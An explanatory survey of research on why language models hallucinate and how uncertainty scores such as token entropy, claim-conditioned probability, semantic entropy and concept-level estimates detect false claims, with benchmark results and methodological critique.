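Kalai and Vempala explain why a model would produce false statements even if its training data had no errors. Their theory concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training data mention a birthday that appears exactly once. By a classical result in statistics, the Good–Turing estimate, about 20 percent of future birthday statements will then concern birthdays absent from the training data. A calibrated model must reserve about that much probability for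 statements it has never seen. But for each unseen birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all the reserved probability goes to falsehoods. In general:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms

The small terms shrink as the training data grows and as the ratio of false statements to true ones rises. The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, and that the training data gives no reason to favour one unseen statement over another. It applies to text written without a prompt. *Innovation* (2026) notes that a version with weaker assumptions depends on the size of the training corpus and becomes vacuous when the corpus is large enough.

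Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to prompts and to the answer "I don't know". They imagine a test that mixes valid statements with random errors in equal numbers. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that:

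error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid responses and δ measures miscalibration at that one threshold. For a birthday absent from training, the test can do no better than chance, so its misclassification rate is about 1/2, and |V|/|E| is only 2/364. The model's error rate on such birthdays must therefore be close to 1 unless δ is large. δ tends to be small after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. If the statements above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would improve the predictions, so training pushes the total towards the right value.

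Under Kalai and Vempala's theory, a calibrated model that invents a birthday should spread its probability over hundreds of dates. An even spread over 365 dates has an entropy of 8.5 bits. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. Kalai and Vempala regard work that detects hallucinations from token probabilities as consistent with their theory.

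Calibration and truthfulness can conflict, though. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors but is badly calibrated. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship on simple word-pair models trained on film facts. Hallucination rose from about 0 to about 50 percent as the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100 percent. Making the models less calibrated by repeating a small part of the training data reduced hallucination by up to 40 percent.

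These arguments concern whether claims a model makes from memory are true. Kalai and Vempala say there is no clear statistical argument that a model must hallucinate when it works from a supplied document, since someone could check its output against the document and filter out the mistakes. The theory also doesn't predict high entropy for every unsupported claim. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears often in training data. If a model adds that date to a summary of an article that doesn't mention it, the claim is unsupported, but its entropy may be very low.

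### What later training does to calibration

The argument from calibration applies best to base models, which have only been pretrained. Developers then train models further to follow instructions and produce answers that people or automatic graders prefer. A chart from OpenAI, which both Kalai papers reprint, shows that GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice test matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and much less well afterwards. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), later training can harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

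*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that learning to predict text should make a model calibrated over the meanings of its answers, provided the model can tell from the question which answers it is likely to give. The argument covers pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, but only for data similar to the training data. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, but doesn't rule it out. In practice, fine-tuning can also harm calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that attributed much of this harm to instruction tuning and synthetic training data.

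Kalai and colleagues partly blame grading for models' guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a guess is always worth making. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose, for instance, telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90 percent confident, and deducting nine points for a mistake. At 90 percent confidence, the expected score is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as for "I don't know".

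*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed models based on Mistral and Llama through successive stages of training. The entropy of the first token fell at each stage, and the number of confident errors grew by as much as 13.7 times. This directly challenges the idea that a model spreads probability over several answers when it guesses. But training can also make a model's probabilities more accurate. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning 12 models on synthetic mathematical distributions made their random choices follow requested probabilities more closely, though this is a different skill from recognising a doubtful claim.

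### Where uncertainty can be read

Token probabilities are only one of the places to measure a model's uncertainty. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token position has a long list of numbers that every part of the network reads and adds to. Liang and colleagues identified four points in this computation where a method can measure spread, and trained a classifier at each point to predict whether an answer was correct. The table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of short factual questions.

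| Where | What a method reads | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component updates | what each part of the network adds | 0.910 | 0.960 |
| Hidden states | the running total of those additions | 0.908 | 0.965 |
| Token probabilities | the prediction for the next token | 0.884 | 0.929 |
| Meanings | the spread of sampled answers, ignoring wording | 0.871 | 0.922 |

The model computes each row from the row above and loses some information each time. The running total doesn't show which part added what, and the meaning of an answer doesn't include its wording. This is harmless if the lost information is irrelevant. On a question of opinion, for example, a model may spread its token probabilities over many phrasings of a single view, so it is better to measure uncertainty over meanings. But on a mathematics problem, every sampled answer may give the same wrong result while the hidden state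 still contains signs of uncertainty. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, would miss that error.

The differences in the table are small, and they are even smaller for the base version of the same model, where AUROC on TriviaQA ranges from 0.884 to 0.901. The classifiers were trained on answers labelled right or wrong. Existing uncertainty methods, most of which have no such training, did no better than the classifier at the same point and often did worse.

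Liang and colleagues stress that uncertainty has no ground truth to compare a score with. Researchers therefore have to choose something else for the score to predict, such as whether the answer is correct or whether it is grounded in the context. They must also choose how to judge whether an answer meets that target, for example by exact match with a reference answer or by similarity of meaning. Only three of the 17 earlier surveys and position papers that Liang and colleagues compare list grounding as a target. The AUROCs in the table are for correctness, so the order of the rows could change if the target were support from a source.

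### Confidence stated in words

A model can also express uncertainty in words, such as "I think" or "I am 80 percent sure". These words don't necessarily match the probabilities the model assigns to its output, but they can still be informative. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites evidence that, in instruction-tuned models, stated confidence is better calibrated than those probabilities.

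Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether each model uses hedging phrases consistently. For 13 models and 11 datasets, they sampled extra responses to each question and measured the model's internal confidence in a sentence as the share of those responses that did not contradict it. They then averaged this confidence for each hedging phrase. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. For Qwen3-32B, the order of the phrases by average confidence had a correlation of 0.27 across datasets, which rose to 0.88 when the absence of a hedge was counted as a phrase. For that model, whether a sentence contains a hedge is therefore more informative than which hedge it contains.

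People and models also attach different levels of confidence to the same words. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings of 115 expressions and used them to score models' answers. For GPT-4o, these scores predicted correctness on science questions 4.7 AUROC points better than entropy did, but they did worse than chance on school mathematics problems. When the researchers instead fitted a value to each expression from a model's own record of right and wrong answers, the scores became about as good as those from methods that sample many answers. Those fitted values reflect how often the answers were correct, so a hedge that predicts errors well may still be a poor indicator of whether a source supports the claim.

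## How well do token probabilities flag unsupported words?

The warning signals that take the least compute use only the probabilities a model produces as it writes. The simplest is the probability of the whole claim, P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where pₜ is the probability the model gave to the t-th token. The uncertainty score is 1 − P.

This score penalises long claims. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each have a joint probability of 0.36, the same as three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, although none of the twenty is doubtful by itself. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the logarithms:

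perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pₜ) = P^(−1/n)

The long claim now gets 1.05 and the short one 1.41, and higher means less certain. The other common scores use the entropy Hₜ of the model's options at each token, and take either its mean or its maximum over the claim:

mean token entropy = (1/n) Σ Hₜ  maximum token entropy = max Hₜ

Averaging can hide an error. If one token out of twenty has an entropy of 3 bits and the rest have 0.1, the maximum is 3 bits but the mean is about 0.25. A single wrong year makes a claim false, however confidently the model wrote the other words. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind FRANQ, reports that the maximum did noticeably better than the mean in preliminary tests. Perplexity, which also averages over tokens,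 did slightly worse than plain probability for all four models the team tested in English.

### When the wording is open

A more serious flaw in all these scores is that uncertainty about wording, such as whether to write "began" or "started", raises them just as uncertainty about a fact does. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "density of an object" when asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume. Only "density" matters to the answer, but "of" can contribute most of the uncertainty.

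Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in a model's next-word probabilities. The probability may be split between different claims that could come next, such as when a person graduated or what they studied. It may be split between different wordings of the same claim, such as "art" and "painting". Only the third kind is a reason to suspect an error, when the probability is split between different answers, such as painting, acting and sculpture.

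Even names and dates can have high entropy when they are correct. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) discusses a biography that correctly lists three films after the words "appearing in films such as". Any of the three could have come first, so each had a fairly low probability at that point.

### Weighting the words that matter

One repair is to count important tokens more heavily. Duan and colleagues call theirs SAR, for "shifting attention to relevance". They delete each token in turn and use a small language model to measure how similar the shortened text is to the original. A token's relevance is one minus that similarity. They then divide the relevances by their total, so that the weights Rₜ add up to 1:

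token-level SAR = Σ Rₜ · (−log pₜ)

Suppose the model gave "density" a probability of 0.9, "of" 0.1, "an" 0.8 and "object" 0.9. If each word's uncertainty is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, "of" accounts for 84 percent of the total. With equal weights, the score is 0.99. If "density" instead has a weight of 0.85 and each of the other words 0.05, the score drops to 0.32.

Weighting the tokens helped very little. Across four chat models and two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and SciQ, token-level SAR had an average AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.675 for the same score without weights and 0.644 for the length-normalised version. The full method reached 0.724, but nearly all of that improvement came from comparing several sampled answers, which the next section covers. Duan and colleagues also tested the method on CoQA, where every question comes with a passage,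 but they graded answers by their word overlap with a reference answer, so they measured correctness rather than support from the passage.

*MARS* (2024) uses weights as exponents:

weighted probability = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × pₙ^wₙ

A weight of 0 removes a token from the score, and weights of 1/n give the ordinary length-normalised probability. Taking the negative logarithm of the score gives the same kind of weighted sum as SAR, so the two methods differ only in where the weights come from. *LUMOS* (2026), which reuses MARS, describes the weights as measuring how much an answer-checking model's verdict changes when part of the response is missing. *MARS* reports consistent gains on three sets of questions that models answered from memory and on one medical set. Its tests cover only English questions with a definite right answer, and do not measure whether a source supports the answer.

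Weighting words by importance does not stop the titles in the film list from being flagged, because the titles are important and have low probabilities. Showing that this uncertainty is harmless requires examining what else the model might have written.

### Claim-Conditioned Probability

This is the idea behind Claim-Conditioned Probability, or CCP, which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced. At each word, the method takes the model's ten most likely candidates and puts each into the sentence in place of the chosen word. An entailment model compares the result with the original. If a candidate entails the original, the method treats it as another wording of the same claim. A candidate that contradicts the original is a rival answer, and a neutral one would have started a different kind of claim. The score is:

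CCP = (probability of candidates that agree) / (probability of candidates that agree or contradict)

Suppose a model has written "born in" and then chooses "1941":

| Candidate | Probability | Compared with "born in 1941" | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 0.5 | agrees | above and below the line |
| 1942 | 0.3 | contradicts | below the line only |
| the | 0.2 | neutral | nowhere |

The raw probability of "1941" is 0.5. Its claim-conditioned probability (CCP) is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, because CCP leaves out "the", which would have led to a place, such as "the village of", instead of a year. If the model had been more likely to name a place, with "the" at 0.6, "1941" at 0.25 and "1942" at 0.15, the raw probability would have halved but CCP would still be 0.625. CCP also adds the probabilities of alternatives that imply the same claim. If the model writes "art" at 0.4 when the alternatives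 are "painting" at 0.3 and "law" at 0.3, CCP is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, since studying painting is a way of studying art.

Function words such as "the" and "of" automatically get a CCP of 1. A claim's score is one minus the product of its words' CCPs. The entailment model's mistakes directly affect this score. If it wrongly labels every alternative year as neutral, only the chosen year remains in the denominator, and the year's CCP is 1.

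Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of 100 famous people. Each prompt gave the person's name and no source. FactScore, an automatic fact-checker, compared each claim with Wikipedia, so the labels show whether a claim is true. In English, CCP's AUROC ranged from 0.58 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.71 for Jais 13b. Plain probability scored 0.54 and 0.64 on the same models. In a biography of Madonna, CCP highlighted a wrong number of Grammy awards, while plain probability highlighted a true claim. For GPT-4's biographies in Arabic, though, CCP scored only 0.56, and two of the simpler scores did no better than chance. Fadeeva and colleagues attribute these low scores to GPT-4 making few errors.

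CCP also had a higher reported AUROC than FactScore itself, 0.78 to 0.72, when people labelled the claims. That comparison used only 100 claims from one model, few of them false, so the gap could be due to chance. It also favours CCP, because FactScore gives a yes-or-no verdict and AUROC rewards finer rankings. Still, it is impressive that CCP came close to FactScore without access to Wikipedia, which FactScore uses.

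### How the scores compare on MUCH

The largest test of these methods on individual claims is *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in English, French, Spanish and German. For each of about 800 factual questions, it contains eight answers from four small open models, along with the probabilities of the 24 most likely candidates at every token. The prompt, which *MMD-Flagger* (2025) reproduces, contains the question and a request to be concise, but no source. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 labelled each claim true or false using extracts from a relevant Wikipedia page.

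Two choices in the benchmark's design affect the results. It keeps only answers for which the two judges agreed on every claim, about three-quarters of the total, which removes many of the hardest cases. It also treats short phrases as "claims", using a simple program that starts a new one at almost every function word or punctuation mark. Splitting the text this way is much faster than using a language model, and the phrases always line up with the model's own tokens.

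On the resulting 20,751 claims, CCP had an AUROC of 0.772, SAR's token weights 0.746, token entropy 0.737, and the probability of the chosen token 0.732. CCP added 124 percent to the time needed to generate the answers, whereas entropy added about 0.5 percent. Fadeeva and colleagues had measured an overhead of only 3 to 8 percent for CCP, but they used different hardware and much longer texts, and did not count the time needed to split the texts into claims.

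CCP catches 48 percent of false claims if users tolerate false alarms on 10 percent of true ones. In an average MUCH answer, about 30 percent of claims are false, so roughly two in three warnings would be right. If CCP had the same detection and false alarm rates on a better model with 5 percent false claims, only one warning in five would be right.

### Kernel Token Contradiction

Several of the same researchers later proposed a way to separate doubt about facts from doubt about wording with less computation. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) replaces the entailment model with word statistics from Wikipedia. The method treats two tokens as competing answers if they often appear next to the same tokens. For example, "699" and "499" both fit after "$1," and would give contradictory prices. "An" and "the" have different neighbours, so the method treats a choice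 between them as a matter of wording.

The score, KTC, takes four steps:

1. For each pair of the 24 likeliest candidates, compute a non-contradiction score w between 0 and 1, equal to one minus the share of their most common neighbours that overlap. If one token is the beginning of the other, w is 1. Put these scores in a matrix A.
2. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the row totals of A, and compute K = exp(−τ(D − A)). The setting τ controls how strongly the candidates blend together when they don't contradict one another.
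3. Let Π be the diagonal matrix of the candidates' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. Compute Π^½ K Π^½ and divide it by the sum of its diagonal to get M.
4. Take the entropy of the eigenvalues λ of M: KTC = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ.

If all the candidates contradict one another, A is zero, K has no effect and KTC equals ordinary token entropy. If none do, the candidates count almost as one, so KTC is close to zero. For example, suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and the other 22 have almost none. With τ at 0.3, KTC is 1 bit if all 24 contradict one another and about 0.07 bits if none do.

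Synonyms should also share neighbours, so shared neighbours may not indicate contradiction. Dentan and colleagues checked this on 300 pairs of words. The average non-contradiction score was 0.86 for synonyms, 0.84 for pairs such as "dog" and "animal", and 0.57 for related words that cannot replace each other, such as "France" and "Germany". The method works best for months, which averaged 0.24. Pairs of animals averaged 0.83, almost as high as synonyms, so the method may fail to detect a model's uncertainty about which animal to name.

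The table gives each method's best result over the settings tried, on two sets of claims. People labelled the first set, which combines parts of MUCH and an older dataset, Mu-SHROOM. The second is the rest of MUCH, with labels from the GPT models. "Early precision" is the average precision while a method is finding its first 20 percent of the false claims. The last column gives the extra time each method takes, as a share of the time taken to write the answers.

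| Method | AUROC, human labels | Early precision, human labels | AUROC, rest of MUCH | Early precision, rest of MUCH | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 3% |
| SAR, token weights | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 6–16%, with a GPU |
| CCP | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 40–163%, with a GPU |
| KTC | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 6% |

Dentan and colleagues emphasise KTC's early precision of 0.78, because a warning system is only useful if most of its first warnings are right. But they chose KTC's settings on the same human-labelled claims they used to measure that precision. On the rest of MUCH, with the settings fixed in advance, KTC's lead over CCP disappeared. Errors in the automatic labels may have hidden it, as they suggest, but the safer conclusion for now is that KTC roughly matches CCP with a small fraction of the computation. Neither improves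 on plain entropy by more than 0.04 in AUROC.

Both papers measure only whether answers are true, not whether their sources support them. Existing datasets with faithfulness labels, such as RAGTruth, don't include token probabilities from the model that wrote the answers, so anyone who wants to test these scores for faithfulness has to generate and label new answers or compute the probabilities with a different model.

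### Finding the wrong name or date

HalluEntity shows where in a sentence the scores go wrong. Its dataset has 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, divided into 18,785 "entities", which are words or short phrases such as a birthplace. About 15 percent of the entities are wrong. The labels come mainly from FactScore's comparisons with Wikipedia, and ChatGPT had no source in its prompt, so this is again a test of whether the text is true, not whether it is faithful to a source.

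The first version of *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh et al., 2025) gives results for Llama3-8B. Each uncertainty score uses the threshold that best balances precision and recall.

| Score | AUROC | Flags that were right | Wrong entities caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| CCP | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
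| SAR, token weights | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

The first three flag far too much. CCP's best threshold marks essentially every entity as wrong, so its precision equals the base rate. SAR raises fewer false alarms but misses half the errors, especially in multi-word names. Removing "Santa" or "Cruz" from "Santa Cruz" barely changes the similarity between the texts, so each half of the name gets a low weight.

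Focus, the best of the five, scores only keywords such as names, nouns and numbers. It uses the model's attention weights to pass uncertainty from earlier words to later ones. It still flags many correct names. Dentan and colleagues left it out of their comparisons because the fast software that most companies use to run models doesn't expose those weights.

Errors are also more common late in a sentence. Of the first six words, 9 percent were wrong, compared with 25 percent of those in the middle and 36 percent of the last six. But models are least certain at the start, when a sentence could go in many directions, and grow more confident as it continues, so token probability gives more false alarms early on and misses more errors near the end.

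These results probably understate how well the scores can work. Yeh and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT's probabilities, so they used the probabilities that 17 other models assigned to its text. Llama may give a low probability to a name that ChatGPT gave a high one, or the reverse. Fadeeva and colleagues had already warned that this substitution biases the evaluation, and CCP's much better results on MUCH, where each model's own probabilities were available, support that warning. The substitution does not affect the pattern of errors late in the sentence, which comes from the labels alone.

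### The first token of a short answer

For short answers, most of the useful information may be in a single token. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, take the first token with real content, after skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". They compute the entropy H of its 100 most likely candidates and define:

first-token confidence = 1 − H / log 100

The result is 1 if one candidate has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. "Canberra" in the first section, with an entropy of 0.75 bits, would score about 0.89. The reasoning is that when a model answers "Who wrote Hamlet?", its first word already commits it to a person.

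Gabriel and Wang compared this with sampling ten more answers and counting how many have the same meaning as the original. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of PopQA and TriviaQA. The models answered with no source in the prompt, and another model judged whether the answers were correct.

| Method | Answers generated | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
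| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning | 11 | 0.793 |
| Agreement in exact wording | 11 | 0.791 |
| Confidence stated as a number | 1 | 0.700 |

The lead over agreement in meaning was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so Gabriel and Wang claim only that their method matches sampling. They also argue that it captures most of what sampling reveals, because the two scores have an average correlation of 0.67 and combining them adds only 0.021 to the AUROC. But that gain is almost as large as the 0.027 lead in the table, so sampling still adds some information.

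Gabriel and Wang also did not test the probability of the whole answer, which takes just as little compute, so their results don't show that the first token is a better signal than the rest of the answer. On TriviaQA, first-token confidence was slightly lower for longer answers from two of the models, even after allowing for correctness.

They warn that the results may not carry over to larger models, long texts or retrieval-augmented generation, and they do not expect the method to catch errors the model makes with high confidence. Long texts are a problem because the method measures uncertainty at the first word, and the first word of a summary seldom commits the model to any of the summary's many claims. Someone could apply the same measure to the first word of each name or date, but this would run into the same problem as the film list, where the first word is uncertain even though every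 title is correct.

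## How is uncertainty measured over meanings, claims and concepts?

When software draws tokens at random, a model can answer the same question differently each time. Sampling methods collect several of these answers and measure how much their meanings vary, ignoring differences in wording.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

The best-known method of this kind, semantic entropy, has three steps:

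1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, as "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris" do. The single word "Paris" also belongs in this group, because the comparison takes the question into account.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups, where P(c) is the probability of group c:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

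In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of the answers that fall in the group. Suppose six out of ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" name Canberra, three name Sydney and one names Melbourne:

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. Ten answers with ten different meanings have an entropy of 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. If all ten answers say Sydney, there is one group and the entropy is 0, the same as if all ten said Canberra.

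When the model's token probabilities are available, a second version adds up the length-normalised probabilities of the answers in each group and divides each sum by the total for all groups. If each Canberra answer has a probability of 0.8, each Sydney answer 0.5 and the Melbourne answer 0.3, the groups' shares become 0.73, 0.23 and 0.05, and the entropy falls to 0.71 nats.

Neither version checks answers against a source. If the source gives Google's founding year as 2001 and the model answers 1998 all ten times, semantic entropy is zero even though the source supports none of the answers. Every method in this section has this limitation, because each compares a model's outputs only with each other.

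The grouping step can also go wrong. In one test, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The software put them in separate groups and so treated a correct answer as doubtful. In another, it grouped "brain" with "central nervous system", although the difference matters when the question is which organ encephalitis inflames.

### What the 2024 study tested

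Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in a 2023 conference paper. The method became widely known through a study in *Nature* by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They do not expect the method to detect errors that a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions it learned in training.

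The main experiment used six open models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school mathematics. For each question, the team sampled ten answers to compute the entropy, and one more at a low temperature, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely. They then tested whether the entropy predicted errors in the low-temperature answer.

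| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, after showing it the sampled answers | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.687 |

Grouping by meaning therefore adds about 0.1 to the AUROC. The version that only counts answers did about as well as the one that uses probabilities, so the method also works with models whose probabilities are unavailable.

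These results concern truth, because Farquhar and colleagues gave the models no source and graded their answers against reference answers. Some of the questions came with passages that contain the answers, but the team left the passages out because the models would have made too few mistakes to study. The best-known result for semantic entropy is therefore not evidence about answers based on a document.

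Longer texts need an extra step, because several versions of the next sentence in a biography may differ only because they cover different facts. The team therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims and, for each claim, had a model write questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the team scored each claim by averaging the semantic entropy over its questions. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

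Measuring semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer, according to *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, the research group behind the method. The extra computation is used to generate more answers and compare them. Probes trained on a model's hidden states can predict semantic entropy without any sampling.

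### What later estimators changed

The 2023 paper averaged the logarithms of the probabilities with equal weight for every sample, while the *Nature* version weights each logarithm by its probability. The two should agree on average, but OATML reports that the weighted version gives much better results. The group also fixed bugs in how the first paper handled tokens, so results from 2023 probably understate how well the method works.

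Ten samples can also miss meanings that the model would occasionally produce. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compare this to a problem in ecology, in which a survey of ten animals is unlikely to find every species in a forest. Their correction uses the same Good–Turing reasoning as the argument about birthdays. If f₁ meanings appear exactly once in n samples, the estimated coverage is C = 1 − f₁/n. The correction then scales down each observed share p and allows for meanings that the sample missed:

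corrected SE = −Σ C·p·ln(C·p) / (1 − (1 − C·p)ⁿ)

In the Australian example, Melbourne is the only answer that appears once, so C is 0.9 and the entropy rises from 0.90 to about 1.06 nats. McCabe and colleagues' preferred version also estimates the number of meanings from how similar the answers are, and uses whichever estimate is larger. They compared three estimators, each using ten samples, against semantic entropy computed from 100 samples. Their preferred version had the smallest error for all five models and all four question sets. For Mistral on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 2.04 to 0.73.

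A better estimate of entropy doesn't necessarily make a much better detector of wrong answers, though. Two of the three methods that ranked highest for detection estimated only the number of different meanings the model could produce. McCabe and colleagues warn that all these scores are best understood as "indicators of semantic diversity". A question such as "Name a mammal" has many correct answers, so a model that knows them all would get a high score.

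Kernel Language Entropy, the third method in the top group, measures how similar each pair of answers is instead of sorting answers into separate groups, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" can count as nearly the same answer. It then computes an entropy from the eigenvalues of the resulting similarity matrix, much as Kernel Token Contradiction does for tokens.

### From whole answers to concepts

SelfCheckGPT (2023) scores sentences instead of whole answers. It samples extra responses and measures how consistent each sentence of the first response is with each extra response. But a single sentence can contain both claims that appear in every response and claims that appear in only one.

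Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *CLUE*, illustrate this with four answers to "Who is the founder of Apple?" All four name Steve Jobs, Steve Wozniak and Ronald Wayne, but their SelfCheckGPT scores range from 0.13 to 0.904 because they add different details. CLUE, which is short for Concept-Level Uncertainty Estimation, scores each idea separately:

1. Sample N answers to the question.
2. Ask a language model to list the concepts in each answer, which are short phrases such as "Apple's establishment in 1976".
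3. Combine the lists into one pool. If an entailment model gives two concepts a score above 0.99 in both directions, keep only one of them.
4. For every answer i and concept j, use the entailment model to compute sᵢⱼ, the probability that the answer is about the concept.
5. Average the negative logarithms:

U(concept j) = −(1/N) Σ log sᵢⱼ

Suppose all five answers clearly contain a concept and score 0.95 each. The concept's uncertainty, calculated with natural logarithms, is then 0.05. It rises to 1.42 if one answer leaves the concept out and scores 0.001, and to 5.54 if four do. This can happen even if none of the answers disagree. Unlike Claim-Conditioned Probability, CLUE discards the entailment model's "neutral" label and divides the probability between entailment and contradiction, so an answer that doesn't mention a concept gets a low score, as does one that contradicts it.

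The Apple example shows the consequences:

| Concept | Uncertainty |
|---|---|
| The three co-founders | 0.004 |
| Apple's establishment in 1976 | 0.175 |
| The iPhone and MacBook as iconic products | 1.629 |
| Ronald Wayne's sale of his stake | 7.965 |

Wang and colleagues present this as a success, because the score separates what the answers share from the details that vary. But Wayne did sell his stake. The concept has a high score because only one of the four answers mentions it, and the question did not call for it. The score therefore partly measures how often the model would mention a claim, not how uncertain the model is that it is true. If asked what Wayne did with his shares, the model might give the same correct answer every time.

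The measured uncertainty can also be too low, because some of the extracted concepts are topics rather than claims. One example is "Definition of Meister", extracted for a question about the German word. Five answers could give five different definitions and still all match that concept, so the uncertainty would be low even though the answers disagree.

### How good is the evidence for CLUE?

Wang and colleagues tested CLUE with GPT-3.5 and five samples per question. The questions came from ELI5-Category, which has paragraph-length answers from Reddit, and from WikiQA and QNLI, whose answers are single sentences. They first checked whether a concept's uncertainty falls as its connection to a reference answer rises. The correlation was moderate for good reference answers (between −0.43 and −0.49), weaker for poor ones (between −0.28 and −0.37), and close to zero for answers taken from unrelated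 questions.

For the detection test, they labelled a concept "hallucinated" if the good reference answer had a low entailment score for it, and "entailed" if the score was high. They left out concepts with scores in between.

| Question set | CLUE's AUROC | Baseline's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ELI5-Category | 0.871 | 0.661 |
| WikiQA | 0.881 | 0.712 |
| QNLI | 0.867 | 0.761 |

The 21 percent improvement reported in the paper's summary matches only the gap of 0.21 on ELI5-Category. The gaps on the other two sets are 0.17 and 0.11. The baseline is also weak, since it only uses the entailment model to check whether the question is relevant to the concept.

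A bigger concern is that the same entailment model computes CLUE's scores and makes the labels. If it fails to recognise a concept in the sampled answers, it will probably fail to recognise it in the reference answer too, and the test will count the shared error as a correct detection. The labels also don't measure truth, because a true detail that a reference answer omits, like Wayne's stake, would count as a hallucination. They don't measure faithfulness to a source either, because GPT-3.5 was not given the reference answers.

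Wang and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to pick the more relevant of two concepts, and separately of two sentences, for 100 questions. CLUE's uncertainty predicted the less relevant concept 91 percent of the time, while SelfCheckGPT predicted the less relevant sentence 58 percent of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because choosing between sentences is harder. In the Apple example, both sentences name all three founders, so they are about equally relevant, but the concept "co-founders of Apple" is obviously more relevant than "Ronald Wayne's stake sale". We would also expect CLUE to predict relevance if it mainly measures how often a model mentions something.

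### Questioning the model about its own claims

One remedy is to ask about each claim directly, as the *Nature* study did for biographies, instead of counting mentions. *IUQ*, or Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026), combines both approaches. It addresses a problem specific to long answers. Once a model has written something false, it tends to continue in a way that is consistent with it, so several samples can contain similar false stories and appear to confirm one another.

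The paper's example is Rory Byrne, an engineer who designs racing cars. Llama 3.3 70B described him as an Irish architect and invented a firm, a tower and two awards for him. Three out of five samples supported the claim that he was an architect. But when the model was asked "What is Rory Byrne's profession?" without the biography, it answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

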